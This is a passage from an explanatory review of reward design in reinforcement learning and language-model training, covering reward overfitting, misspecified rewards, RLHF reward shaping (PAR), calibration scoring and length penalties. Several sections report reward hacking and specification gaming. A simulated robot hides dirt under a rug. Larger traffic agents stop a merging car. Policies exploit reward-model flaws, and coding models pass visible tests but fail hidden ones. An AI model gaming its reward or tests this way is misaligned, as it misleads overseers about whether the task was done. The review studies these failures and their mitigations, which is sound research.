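A tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on about 56 percent of pairs, little more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Of the six correlations between algorithms, only the one between PPO and A2C differs clearly from zero. For those two algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric.

Chance can also produce low correlations. If many rewards work about equally well, ten runs are too few to rank them reliably, and even two repetitions of the same experiment would rank them differently. Booth and colleagues therefore ran the most extreme cases again. Across 1,000 runs with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], Q-learning agents were fed for an average of about 12,600 steps during training when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 94,300 when it was 0.8.

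The other extreme case compared two algorithms, DDQN and A2C, on the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0]. DDQN at first totaled 232,055 fed steps and A2C only 107. In 30 new runs, they averaged about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank, as one would expect after retesting the largest of many differences, but DDQN still had about nine times as many fed steps. Some rewards clearly work better with one algorithm than another, though the low tau values may overstate how many.

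### What this means for comparing algorithms

Booth and colleagues call a reward "overfit" if it beats an alternative in the setting where the designer tested it but does worse across a wider range of settings. Suppose a team adjusts a reward until its new algorithm performs well. If the team then runs an older algorithm on the same reward, the older one may do worse only because nobody adjusted the reward for it.

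Ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a system to see whether performance falls, have the same problem. If the researchers tuned the reward with the component in place, removing the component may lower performance because the reward no longer suits the algorithm, even if the component would add nothing under a reward chosen without it.

The low taus show that the order of rewards changes with the algorithm. One algorithm could still beat another under every reward, so the taus do not show that published comparisons usually pick the wrong winner. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, ranked seven learned simulators by the success of robots trained with them. The order stayed largely the same under different reward designs, with Spearman correlations of up to 0.957, where 1 means identical order. Those rewards were learned judges of the same tasks, so they probably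 differed much less than the rewards in Hungry Thirsty.

In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found that rewards and algorithm settings also depend on each other outside gridworlds. In a simulated moon landing, they varied one algorithm setting together with one reward weight, trying 100 values of each and running every combination ten times. The best value of one often depended on the other, more strongly for some pairs than others. They then searched for good settings and weights jointly in four environments, which clearly beat the baseline in two and was competitive in the other two. The search changed the weights of reward terms and, in some cases, the reward's overall scale, but not the functional form of the terms.

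Tuning, like the choice of reward, can distort a comparison between algorithms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that the amount of tuning each algorithm receives can change which one performs best. A fair comparison should therefore give every algorithm the same budget for tuning both its settings and its reward.

Booth and colleagues suggest that researchers define the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a setting they may tune for each algorithm. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) similarly recommends separating the problem used for training from the problem used for evaluation and comparing algorithms only on the latter.

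Researchers who want to compare rewards instead of algorithms can average results over many training settings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used three algorithms, six learning rates, three rates of random exploration and ten random seeds. That comes to 540 training runs for each reward, which few projects outside a gridworld could manage.

Changes to the environment can expose overfitting too. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used an automated search to find a reward that helped agents learn. When the researchers later added a free reset action like the one in Metoyer's grid world, agents trained on that reward did worse than agents trained on the task alone.

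### What trained practitioners wrote

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Most were graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, thinking aloud as they worked. They received $40, and the ten whose agents did best on the task metric were to receive another $10.

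To check a submitted reward, the researchers computed an approximately optimal policy for it, using the participant's discount factor. They counted the reward as valid if that policy did as well on the task metric as the optimal policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 remained valid when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 percent, did not encode the task in every layout that participants had been told to handle. Because the researchers computed these policies directly, exploration problems cannot explain the failures.

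One participant submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], giving 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. Of the two states in between, the participant preferred being hungry but not thirsty (0.3) to being thirsty but not hungry (−0.35). These judgments sound sensible, but the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on a 4 × 4 grid. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 per step. An agent that goes to eat passes through three stages:

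| Stage | Steps | Points per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | about 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Walk back to the water, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9 |

The round trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, while drinking for the same 28 steps earns 8.4. The calculation overstates the reward from eating, because it assumes the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. With a 10 percent chance of thirst at each step, the agent would complete the nine steps without getting thirsty only about 39 percent of the time.

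The participant ranked the states by how good it is to be in them, but the agent maximizes the sum of the points over time. As in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the agent does better by staying where a modest reward is always available. The problem was the size of the gaps between the states' rewards, not the ranking alone. The reward [−0.02, −0.01, −0.015, 1.0] puts the four states in the same order, but under it the round trip earns about 9.7 points, while staying at the water for 28 steps loses about 0.3.

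Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants talked about how good each state was in itself, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. One participant warned aloud that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty would keep it at the water, yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which does that when the food and water are far apart.

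The sessions also suggested overfitting. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them dropped a reward that produced 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which produced 1,031.

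This is weaker evidence of overfitting than the large experiment provides. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four per 200-step episode. The researchers also tested the rewards without each participant's own algorithm, so the count includes anyone who chose a worse reward, whether or not it suited the algorithm they were using.

All but one of the 30 participants chose a reward function that differed from the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], although any of the available algorithms could have learned from that metric. The same paper's survey of 24 practitioners suggests that such trial and error is also common in real projects. But participants in the sessions had only an hour to work on a deliberately small problem, so the 53 percent failure rate is not an estimate of how often professional teams get a reward wrong.

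### Removing one design choice at a time

The reward is only one of the things engineers prepare by hand before training a robot. Park and colleagues took three standard simulated robotics tasks and removed the hand-made choices one at a time. The tasks were AllegroHand, in which a robot hand turns an object; Humanoid, in which a two-legged robot walks; and Anymal, in which a four-legged robot follows movement commands.

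The "unshaped" version of each choice requires little or no engineering. For example, unshaped actions set the motor torques directly, whereas the original AllegroHand environment lets the policy choose target joint positions and smooths them. Unshaped observations give the policy the simulator's entire raw state. A sparse reward depends only on the actual objective. Without early termination, an episode runs to its time limit even if the robot drops the object or falls over. The researchers scored every trained policy in an environment with none of the hand-made choices.

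| Design used in training | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hand-made choices | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Unshaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Unshaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

AllegroHand's performance fell to zero without the engineers' reward, but it also fell to zero when the researchers removed early termination or trained from a single starting state. Humanoid kept 69 percent of its score with a sparse reward, but almost none with unshaped actions and none with unshaped observations. In Anymal, the reward, actions and observations each made a large difference, while early termination made almost none.

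Some hand-made choices lowered the score. When AllegroHand trained on a single goal instead of a variety, its score rose from 38,777 to 141,155. The test probably also used a single goal, in which case varied training would have prepared the policy for situations that the test never included. The table lists one score per condition with no measure of spread, so small differences, such as −45 versus −43 for Anymal, mean little.

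Park and colleagues then asked whether an engineer could improve these choices one at a time. They ran a search that switched components between their original and unshaped versions, making the single change that helped most at each step. Every task had several combinations that no single change could improve, even though a better combination existed. Reaching a better one required changing two to four components at once. The best reward can therefore depend on how engineers have set up the robot's actions and observations, as well as on the algorithm.

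Park and colleagues argue from these results that preparing environments by hand is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning for many robot tasks. They note that practitioners tend to use a standard algorithm with default settings and spend their effort on the environment. They criticize common benchmarks for already including such hand-made choices, which can make a new algorithm look more general than it is. They want benchmarks that start with unshaped environments and measure all the resources needed to get a robot to work.

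The ablations are strong evidence that these choices affect results. They are less direct evidence that reward design is a bottleneck, because an essential component may take an engineer only ten minutes to design. Establishing that this work is the main obstacle would require measuring how long it takes and comparing that with the time spent on other parts of a project.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

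Computing an optimal policy is practical in a gridworld but not in most realistic simulations, so a designer may miss a flaw in a reward until an agent becomes capable enough to exploit it. Pan and colleagues studied this problem by devising nine flawed rewards across four environments: traffic control, a government's response to a pandemic, blood-glucose treatment and an Atari game. One of the pandemic rewards, for example, left out the political damage from restrictions.

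"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) describes experiments in which agents were trained on flawed rewards and made more capable through larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions or less noisy observations. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one.

In one traffic simulation, cars merge onto a highway and the agent controls some of them. The flawed reward uses average speed instead of commuting time. Policies with small networks merged into the traffic as intended. Policies with larger networks learned to stop the merging car on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway move faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car made the average commuting time worse. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of this behavior.

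Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a divergence of this kind, and in four of those five the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed some level of capability. In Pan and colleagues' classification, misweighting is the error closest to a mistake of shape. Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to a divergence, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or covered too little of the task. This is weak evidence that errors of shape are milder, because there were only nine rewards and the result depends on how severe the researchers made each error.

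*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments. In every case, the flawed reward was positively correlated with the true one in situations that an ordinary policy encountered. The agent did harm by moving to situations where that correlation no longer held. A designer who checks a reward only against ordinary behavior could therefore approve one that fails in training.

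A common precaution is to penalize a policy for choosing different actions than a trusted policy would. *Correlated Proxies* found it more effective to penalize differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. In the highway example, a few unusual decisions to brake can leave a car standing on a ramp for a long time, so a small change in the policy's actions can greatly change the states it visits.

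Studies of coding models differ on how capability relates to exploitation. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking in a coding environment appeared only above a certain model size, much like the sudden changes in the traffic simulation. But in *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest models kept some gap. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, so the gaps were smaller because the stronger models' programs passed more of the hidden tests. *SpecBench* compares models of different general ability, while Pan and colleagues trained agents of different capability on the same flawed reward, so both results can be right.

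*SimHack* (2026) reports some success in predicting when detectable reward hacking will begin before the full training run starts. Its predictions held up across changes in model size, learning rate, number of attempts and prompt order. The method is a tool for comparing the risks of different training plans and does not reproduce every detail of a run.

### A gap built in by design

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a robot on a 5 × 5 grid, small enough to account for every point of reward. The robot can vacuum up dirt from four cells and carry it to a bin one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. Its reward depends on a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so it earns the same for picking up dirt as for covering it. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

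An agent trained on the sensor's count for 500 episodes finished with a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered nothing. The flaw is in the measurement, as with the flipped Lego block, so a different curve would not fix it.

Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or finished an episode still carrying some. The new agent also reached a sensor score of 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units. Each unit that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's possession at the end, so over an episode:

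gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost

where the cost counts units covered or still carried. A designer who subtracts exactly 1 point for each unit of cost recovers the true reward. With a penalty of 2, the agent's total becomes deliveries minus cost, apart from the bonuses that Osei added to speed up learning.

The equation makes the repair easy to understand, but also shows that it requires detecting both covering and undelivered dirt. Anyone who can detect both can calculate the number of deliveries, even though the agent never receives the true reward directly. In real tasks, designers often use a cheap sensor because they lack this information.

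The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The repaired agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the original agent never saw. Osei tested the trained agents on a single layout. Osei writes that the repaired agent abandoned no dirt, but the paper's figures include a cost of 1 with no covering, which means the robot was still carrying one unit when time ran out.

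### Changing only the curve

Most of these experiments change more than the shape of a score. Park and colleagues replaced an engineered reward with a sparse one, which removed terms from it. Pan and colleagues and Osei mostly studied rewards that measured the wrong thing or left something out. The researchers also knew the true objective exactly, so they could count every failure. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not readily apply to tasks where it is hard to define a metric for the true objective.

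A few narrower comparisons help separate a reward function's effect on learning speed from its effect on the final policy. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to rotate a crystal into a target orientation using two different reward functions. One gave feedback on the direction and size of each movement. The other, a sparse reward, subtracted 1 point per step and gave 100 points for reaching the target. The sparse reward slowed learning, but both agents performed equally well by the end of training.

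*NFQ2.0* (2025) made a similar change in CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It removed the terms that guided the agent towards the goal and left only a cost that encouraged the agent to get there quickly. After five runs, the researchers advised against using this cost alone when learning from scratch in practical applications, where training time and reliability matter. However, adding a single successful demonstration to the initial data made learning faster and more consistent, so better data can partly replace the guiding terms in a reward.

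The pass mark for earning a reward can affect the final policy as well as the speed of learning. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) analyzed a simple learner that makes a series of decisions and gets a reward if enough of them are right. Lowering the required number made early learning faster, because the agent earned rewards more often. But it also rewarded some wrong decisions, so the agent ended up less accurate than with a stricter pass mark.

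In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) tested reward curves for controlling a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The agent adjusts the machine's control coils to keep the plasma in a desired position and shape. For each error, such as the distance between the actual and desired plasma boundary, the designer chooses a "good" value and a "bad" value. The score is 1 when the error is at or below the good value, and it falls rapidly towards 0 once the error exceeds the bad value. Adjusting these two values changes the curve without changing how the error is measured.

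Among the variants that Tracey and colleagues compared, a narrow, demanding reward range had the greatest impact. With a wide range, an agent that is already fairly accurate has little more reward to gain. A narrow range continues to reward improvement, though it gives less guidance to an agent that is still far from the target. Their full set of changes improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 percent in simulation, but it included changes to the agent and its training as well as to the reward.

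The controller also needs a rule for combining the scores of several errors. Tracey and colleagues use a weighted average with a parameter, α, that can shift the emphasis to the worst score. For two equally weighted scores of 1 and 0.2, the combined reward is 0.6 when α is 0 and about 0.21 when α is −5. At −5, the agent gains almost nothing by improving scores that are already high, so it has to work on its largest error.

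## Language-model experiments that change the shape of the score

A language model usually gets one score for a whole answer, so a designer can easily change the shape of the score without changing what the grader measures. The designer can set the penalty for a wrong answer relative to no answer, cap the score, give partial credit, deduct points for length, or make the score fall once the measured quantity passes a set level.

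### Wrong answers and missing answers

A simple grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns nothing. Answering therefore has a higher average score whenever p is above zero, so training on this grader favors guessing.

Suppose the grader instead subtracts λ points for a wrong answer and still gives 0 for declining. The expected score for answering is then

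p − λ(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A designer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t can solve for the penalty:

λ = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a confidence threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60 percent sure would earn an average of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 by answering, so it does better to decline, which scores 0.

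Giving credit for declining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. A grader might give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for declining. Multiplying these scores by 4 and subtracting 3 turns them into 1, −3 and 0. This kind of change does not affect GRPO's updates, so the two graders would train a model identically.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. They argue that models keep guessing partly because widely used tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions of existing tests, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not measure how much a penalty would change a trained model.

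The grader can already tell right, wrong and missing answers apart, so its only mistake is in the shape of the score, meaning the points it gives to each. But correcting the points can cause a new problem during training. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of a set of hard problems and could reach 90 percent with practice. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, its attempts earn −1.8 on average, so training initially pushes it to decline. If it learns to decline every time, it never produces the correct answers it could learn from. Jueng's agent failed in a similar way when it settled for the nearby pit. A designer could avoid this by starting with a low penalty and raising it as the model improves.

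### Rewarding accurate confidence

The penalty builds one threshold into the model's training. The alternative is to train the model to state its confidence and let each user choose a threshold. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares these two approaches for yes-or-no predictions. If a false positive has loss c₁ and a false negative has loss c₀, the best rule is to act when the probability of a positive outcome is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₀). For a model deciding whether to answer, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining a question it would have got right loses 1 point, so the threshold is again λ/(1 + λ).

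Training a model to state its confidence honestly requires what statisticians call a strictly proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster does best only by reporting the probability it actually holds. Squared error is an example. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add it to the usual reward for correctness. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

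c − (q − c)²

For an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². It is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence. Under the plain right-or-wrong reward, the model can state complete certainty every time without losing reward.

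Damani and colleagues found that their reward made the model's stated confidence considerably more accurate without lowering its share of correct answers, including on kinds of questions it had not trained on. Ordinary training on correctness alone made the stated confidence less accurate.

If the designer triples the weight of the confidence term, the average reward under honest reporting becomes p − 3p(1 − p). A model whose best answer has a one-in-three chance of being right (p = 1/3) would then average −0.33 for giving it. The model could get 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. A weight of 1 is the largest at which a deliberately wrong answer never beats an honest attempt. With the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, no weight prevents this, because the penalty for confident errors is unlimited. At a weight of 1, a deliberately wrong answer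 beats an honest attempt unless the model is at least about 65 percent sure. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore covers only bounded scoring rules.

Gans gives a reason to prefer training for accurate probabilities. If a designer weights errors on positive cases three times as heavily as errors on negative ones, a model that estimates the probability of a positive at 25 percent should report 50 percent. Anyone who knows the weights can, in principle, convert the report back. But in practice training also discourages extreme predictions, and this can push the reports for different cases so close together that no later adjustment can separate them. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained without such weights is at least as useful for every decision a user might face.

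One of those conditions can fail for common choices of weights, and the result assumes users apply the right threshold. Gans shows that building the costs into training can be better when people find probabilities hard to use. A penalty for wrong answers therefore suits a product with one stable cost of error, while a confidence score suits a model whose users face different costs. Gans's results are theoretical and come from a model of binary prediction.

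### Bounded and saturating rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluator is typically a learned reward model, whose scores have no built-in upper limit. Early in training, answers with higher scores tend to be better. Later, the policy can find answers that score very highly because of flaws in the reward model.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether changing the curve of the score helps. By "reward shaping" they mean transforming the reward model's score, not adding intermediate rewards. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), takes the score r of the policy's answer, subtracts the score r_ref of an answer to the same prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and passes the difference through a sigmoid:

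reward = 1/(1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one. At the start of training the two answers score about the same, so the difference is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02.

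Fu and colleagues give two reasons for the flat top. They find high scores more prone to reward hacking, so the policy should gain little by pursuing them. Large rewards also interfere with PPO, the training algorithm in their main experiments. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and the critic learns poorly when rewards vary widely. They prove that bounded rewards limit this variation, but the bound is loose, allowing a variance of a million with their discount factor of 0.999. The limit for a single score is more informative, since a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

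The first experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and about 33,000 training examples. The reward model scored the preferred answer higher in about 70 percent of test comparisons. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the raw score and seven other methods after one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers on two standard tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The win rates below compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning and are adjusted for answer length.

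| Method | What it changes | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | Nothing | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0 | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Reg | Regularizes the reward model's training | 0.0 | 1.45 | 1,868 |
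| Meanstd | Subtracts the running mean, divides by the standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clip | Cuts off scores far from the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Minmax | Rescales scores between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| LSC | Takes the logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| PAR | Takes a sigmoid of the centered score | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers became almost worthless. PAR prevented this and did best on both tests, but the comparison gives only limited support for its particular curve. Minmax came within four points of PAR's win rate even though it only shifts and rescales the scores at any moment, while Meanstd, which also shifts and rescales them, failed completely.

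Some of PAR's benefit could come from smaller rewards rather than from the sigmoid's shape. The training reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 makes that penalty count for more. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and the win rate improved even though the reward model's score fell. A cleaner test would compare the sigmoid with a straight line of the same slope at zero, under the same drift penalty.

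Other tests give evidence about the shape of the curve. Capping the score at 5 reduced reward hacking. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, with its midpoint at a difference of 3. Its slope at the start of training is almost 700 times smaller than PAR's. The model improved more slowly at first, then started to exploit the reward model after passing the steep part. Centering the score on the reference answer consistently gave higher win rates than applying the same kind of curve to the raw score.

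A second set of experiments used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, and four base models.

| Base model | PPO with the raw score | PPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Win rate declines after about 10,000 steps | Win rate keeps improving |
| Gemma2-9B | Reward hacking from about 1,500 steps, win rate later falls to zero | Stable throughout |
| Llama3.1-8B | Collapse between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps | Win rate stays above 60 percent |
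| Qwen3-4B-Base | Gradual improvement | Gradual improvement |

The three models that failed with the raw score did not fail with PAR before training ended, so the experiments give only a minimum for how long PAR delays over-optimization. In the first experiment, the model trained with PAR had still not failed after a second pass through the data.

PAR seems to delay the problem rather than remove it. A sigmoid always rises, so for any prompt the answer with the highest raw score also has the highest PAR reward. If that answer exploits a flaw in the reward model, training still pushes the policy toward it, though much more weakly. Fu and colleagues report only a modest benefit. PAR had little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint, the best version of the model saved during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so engineers have more time to stop training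 before quality falls.

PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic and already rescales scores within each group. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from preference pairs without computing a reward, also did well on this data. Fu and colleagues did not test PAR on reasoning tasks.

Two of the paper's authors checked the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, by rating 200 comparisons for the 2-billion-parameter model trained with PAR. One preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0 percent of cases and the other in 71.5 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for the judge. On individual comparisons, each agreed with the judge about 75 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 78 percent of the time. The automated ratings seem reasonable on average for this model, but the check did not include any of the rival methods.

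The flat top of PAR's curve is useful because the reward model becomes unreliable there. The curve does not describe the true value of an answer, and people may well value a much better answer far more. The best shape for a score can therefore depend on how accurate the measurement is at each level, as well as on the target.

### Partial credit

Suppose a coding model can either write a program that reliably passes eight of ten tests or try a more ambitious approach that passes all ten with probability p and two otherwise. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the safe program scores 0.8 and the ambitious approach has an expected reward of p + 0.2(1 − p), which is higher only if p is above 0.75. If only a perfect program earns a reward, the ambitious approach has the higher expected reward at any p above zero.

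The designer can choose anything in between by raising the share of tests passed to a power:

| Score for passing a share s of the tests | Score for the safe program | Ambitious approach is better when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| s³ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| s¹⁰ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 if s = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right scoring curve depends on how the program will be used. Passing eight of the ten tests may be worth most of the full score if a programmer will finish the program by hand, but nothing if a company will run it unchanged. Partial credit, like credit for declining to answer, makes a safe result more attractive compared with an attempt that might fail.

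All-or-nothing grading also makes hard tasks slow to learn. If a model solves a task 1 percent of the time, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success only about 47 percent of the time, and a group of 8 only 8 percent. In the remaining groups every attempt scores zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Partial credit avoids this, but it can train the model on a different task, much as the lower pass mark did in *The RL Perceptron*.

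In the rubric experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a single overall rating beat a weighted sum. The single rating also left the judge to combine the criteria, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of finer or coarser grading.

### Length penalties

Designers may penalize length because longer answers cost more to produce, or because reward models tend to score them higher. Fu and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who found that longer answers can account for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF.

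A designer can measure length perfectly and still choose a harmful formula. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem after L tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning is 1 − e^(−L/d), where a larger d means a harder problem. The simplest penalty subtracts λL from the score of every answer, right or wrong. The model then does best to stop when one more token adds less than λ to its chance of success, which gives

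L = d ln(1/(λd))

or no reasoning at all if λd is 1 or more. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, using a penalty of 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens. One applies the penalty only to correct answers. The other charges nothing up to 2,000 tokens and gives no credit beyond that.

| Problem | Penalty on every answer | Penalty on correct answers only | Free up to 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
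| Easy (d = 500) | 1,151 tokens, 90% solved | 1,089 tokens, 89% solved | 2,000 tokens, 98% solved |
| Medium (d = 2,000) | 1,833 tokens, 60% solved | 1,880 tokens, 61% solved | 2,000 tokens, 63% solved |
| Hard (d = 5,000) | 0 tokens, 0% solved | 2,214 tokens, 36% solved | 2,000 tokens, 33% solved |

A length penalty on every answer and a length penalty on only correct answers have almost the same effect on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, penalizing every answer teaches the model to fail quickly, because a short failure is penalized less than a long attempt. Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes that incentive. The fixed limit also avoids this problem, but it doesn't encourage short answers on easy problems.

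GRPO can make the problem worse. If every attempt in a group fails and the length penalty applies to all of them, their scores differ only by length, so training favors the shortest failure. Because GRPO rescales the differences within a group, reducing the penalty weight λ does little to protect reasoning on problems that the model always or never solves.

Fu and colleagues' results show that removing length from the measurement may not be enough. ODIN trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality output during reinforcement learning. Yet it produced the longest answers of any method in their comparison, about four times the original length, and won none of its comparisons. PAR has no length term, but its answers were only about a third longer than the original model's. In this experiment, preventing the policy from pursuing extreme scores limited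 length better than trying to measure quality separately. The experiment used one small model and one set of training settings, so it does not show that ODIN fails in general.

### When the feedback has a right amount

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can follow objectives that have a target amount or diminishing returns. The researchers did not train the models. At each step, they gave a model a text description of its situation, asked it to choose one or two numbers, and then told it the reward. The reward had the correct shape, so a failure means that the model misread or stopped following a stated target. The experiment did not test what happens when an evaluator states the target wrongly.

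They used two small models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times per model for 100 steps:

- Sustainability: harvest potatoes from a stock that regrows more slowly when little is left.
- One set point: keep an internal level near its target while random changes push it up or down.
- Two set points: do the same for two independent levels. The model can consume to raise a level but can't lower it, so after overshooting it has to wait.
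- Diminishing returns: divide up to 10 units per step between two goals, each of which pays less per unit as its total grows.

Both models largely succeeded with one set point. With two, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one resource, sometimes neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, 25 and 30 over the next three steps. With a few interruptions, it kept increasing the amount per step up to 325. The target level for the resource was 100, and its level at the end of the run was 10,978 above that.

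On the task with diminishing returns, both models often put all their units into one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first goal. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. If the reward from each goal grew with the logarithm of its total, an extra unit would have been worth seven times as much to the neglected goal as to the favored one. Telling the models in the prompt that balance was beneficial improved performance but did not eliminate the failures. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split but was giving everything to the second goal by step 6.

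Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish example runs and the raw data, but no overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages hide the pattern because failures start at different steps, and a run that favors the first goal cancels out one that favors the second. Those are good reasons not to average the trajectories, but it would still be possible to count how many of the ten runs failed under a fixed definition. Without that count, "frequently" is hard to interpret, and readers can't compare the models or measure how much the hint helped.

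The runs also do not establish the cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may default to unbounded maximization, perhaps because their training added up different objectives linearly. They also suggest that a model may start copying the pattern of its own recent actions.

Several details fit copying better than maximizing. The runaway amounts of 15, 20, 25 and 30 form a simple sequence. In another run that overshot its target, GPT-4o mini later chose 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 in successive steps, and counting down does not maximize consumption. On the sustainability task, the same model repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the potato stock was at its maximum, so it was taking too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku did harvest too greedily on that task, though it never used up the stock.

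Testing the training hypothesis would require training copies of one model on the same objectives with different curves, then running them on these tasks. Newer models might also do better, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

### The case for set points and its limits

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that designers should use bounded or concave objectives much more widely. Their argument starts from biology, where too much food or heat harms an organism directly. A reward that always increases with quantity therefore misspecifies the goal, even when there are no side effects. For goals without a natural limit, such as acquiring resources, they recommend diminishing returns instead of a set point.

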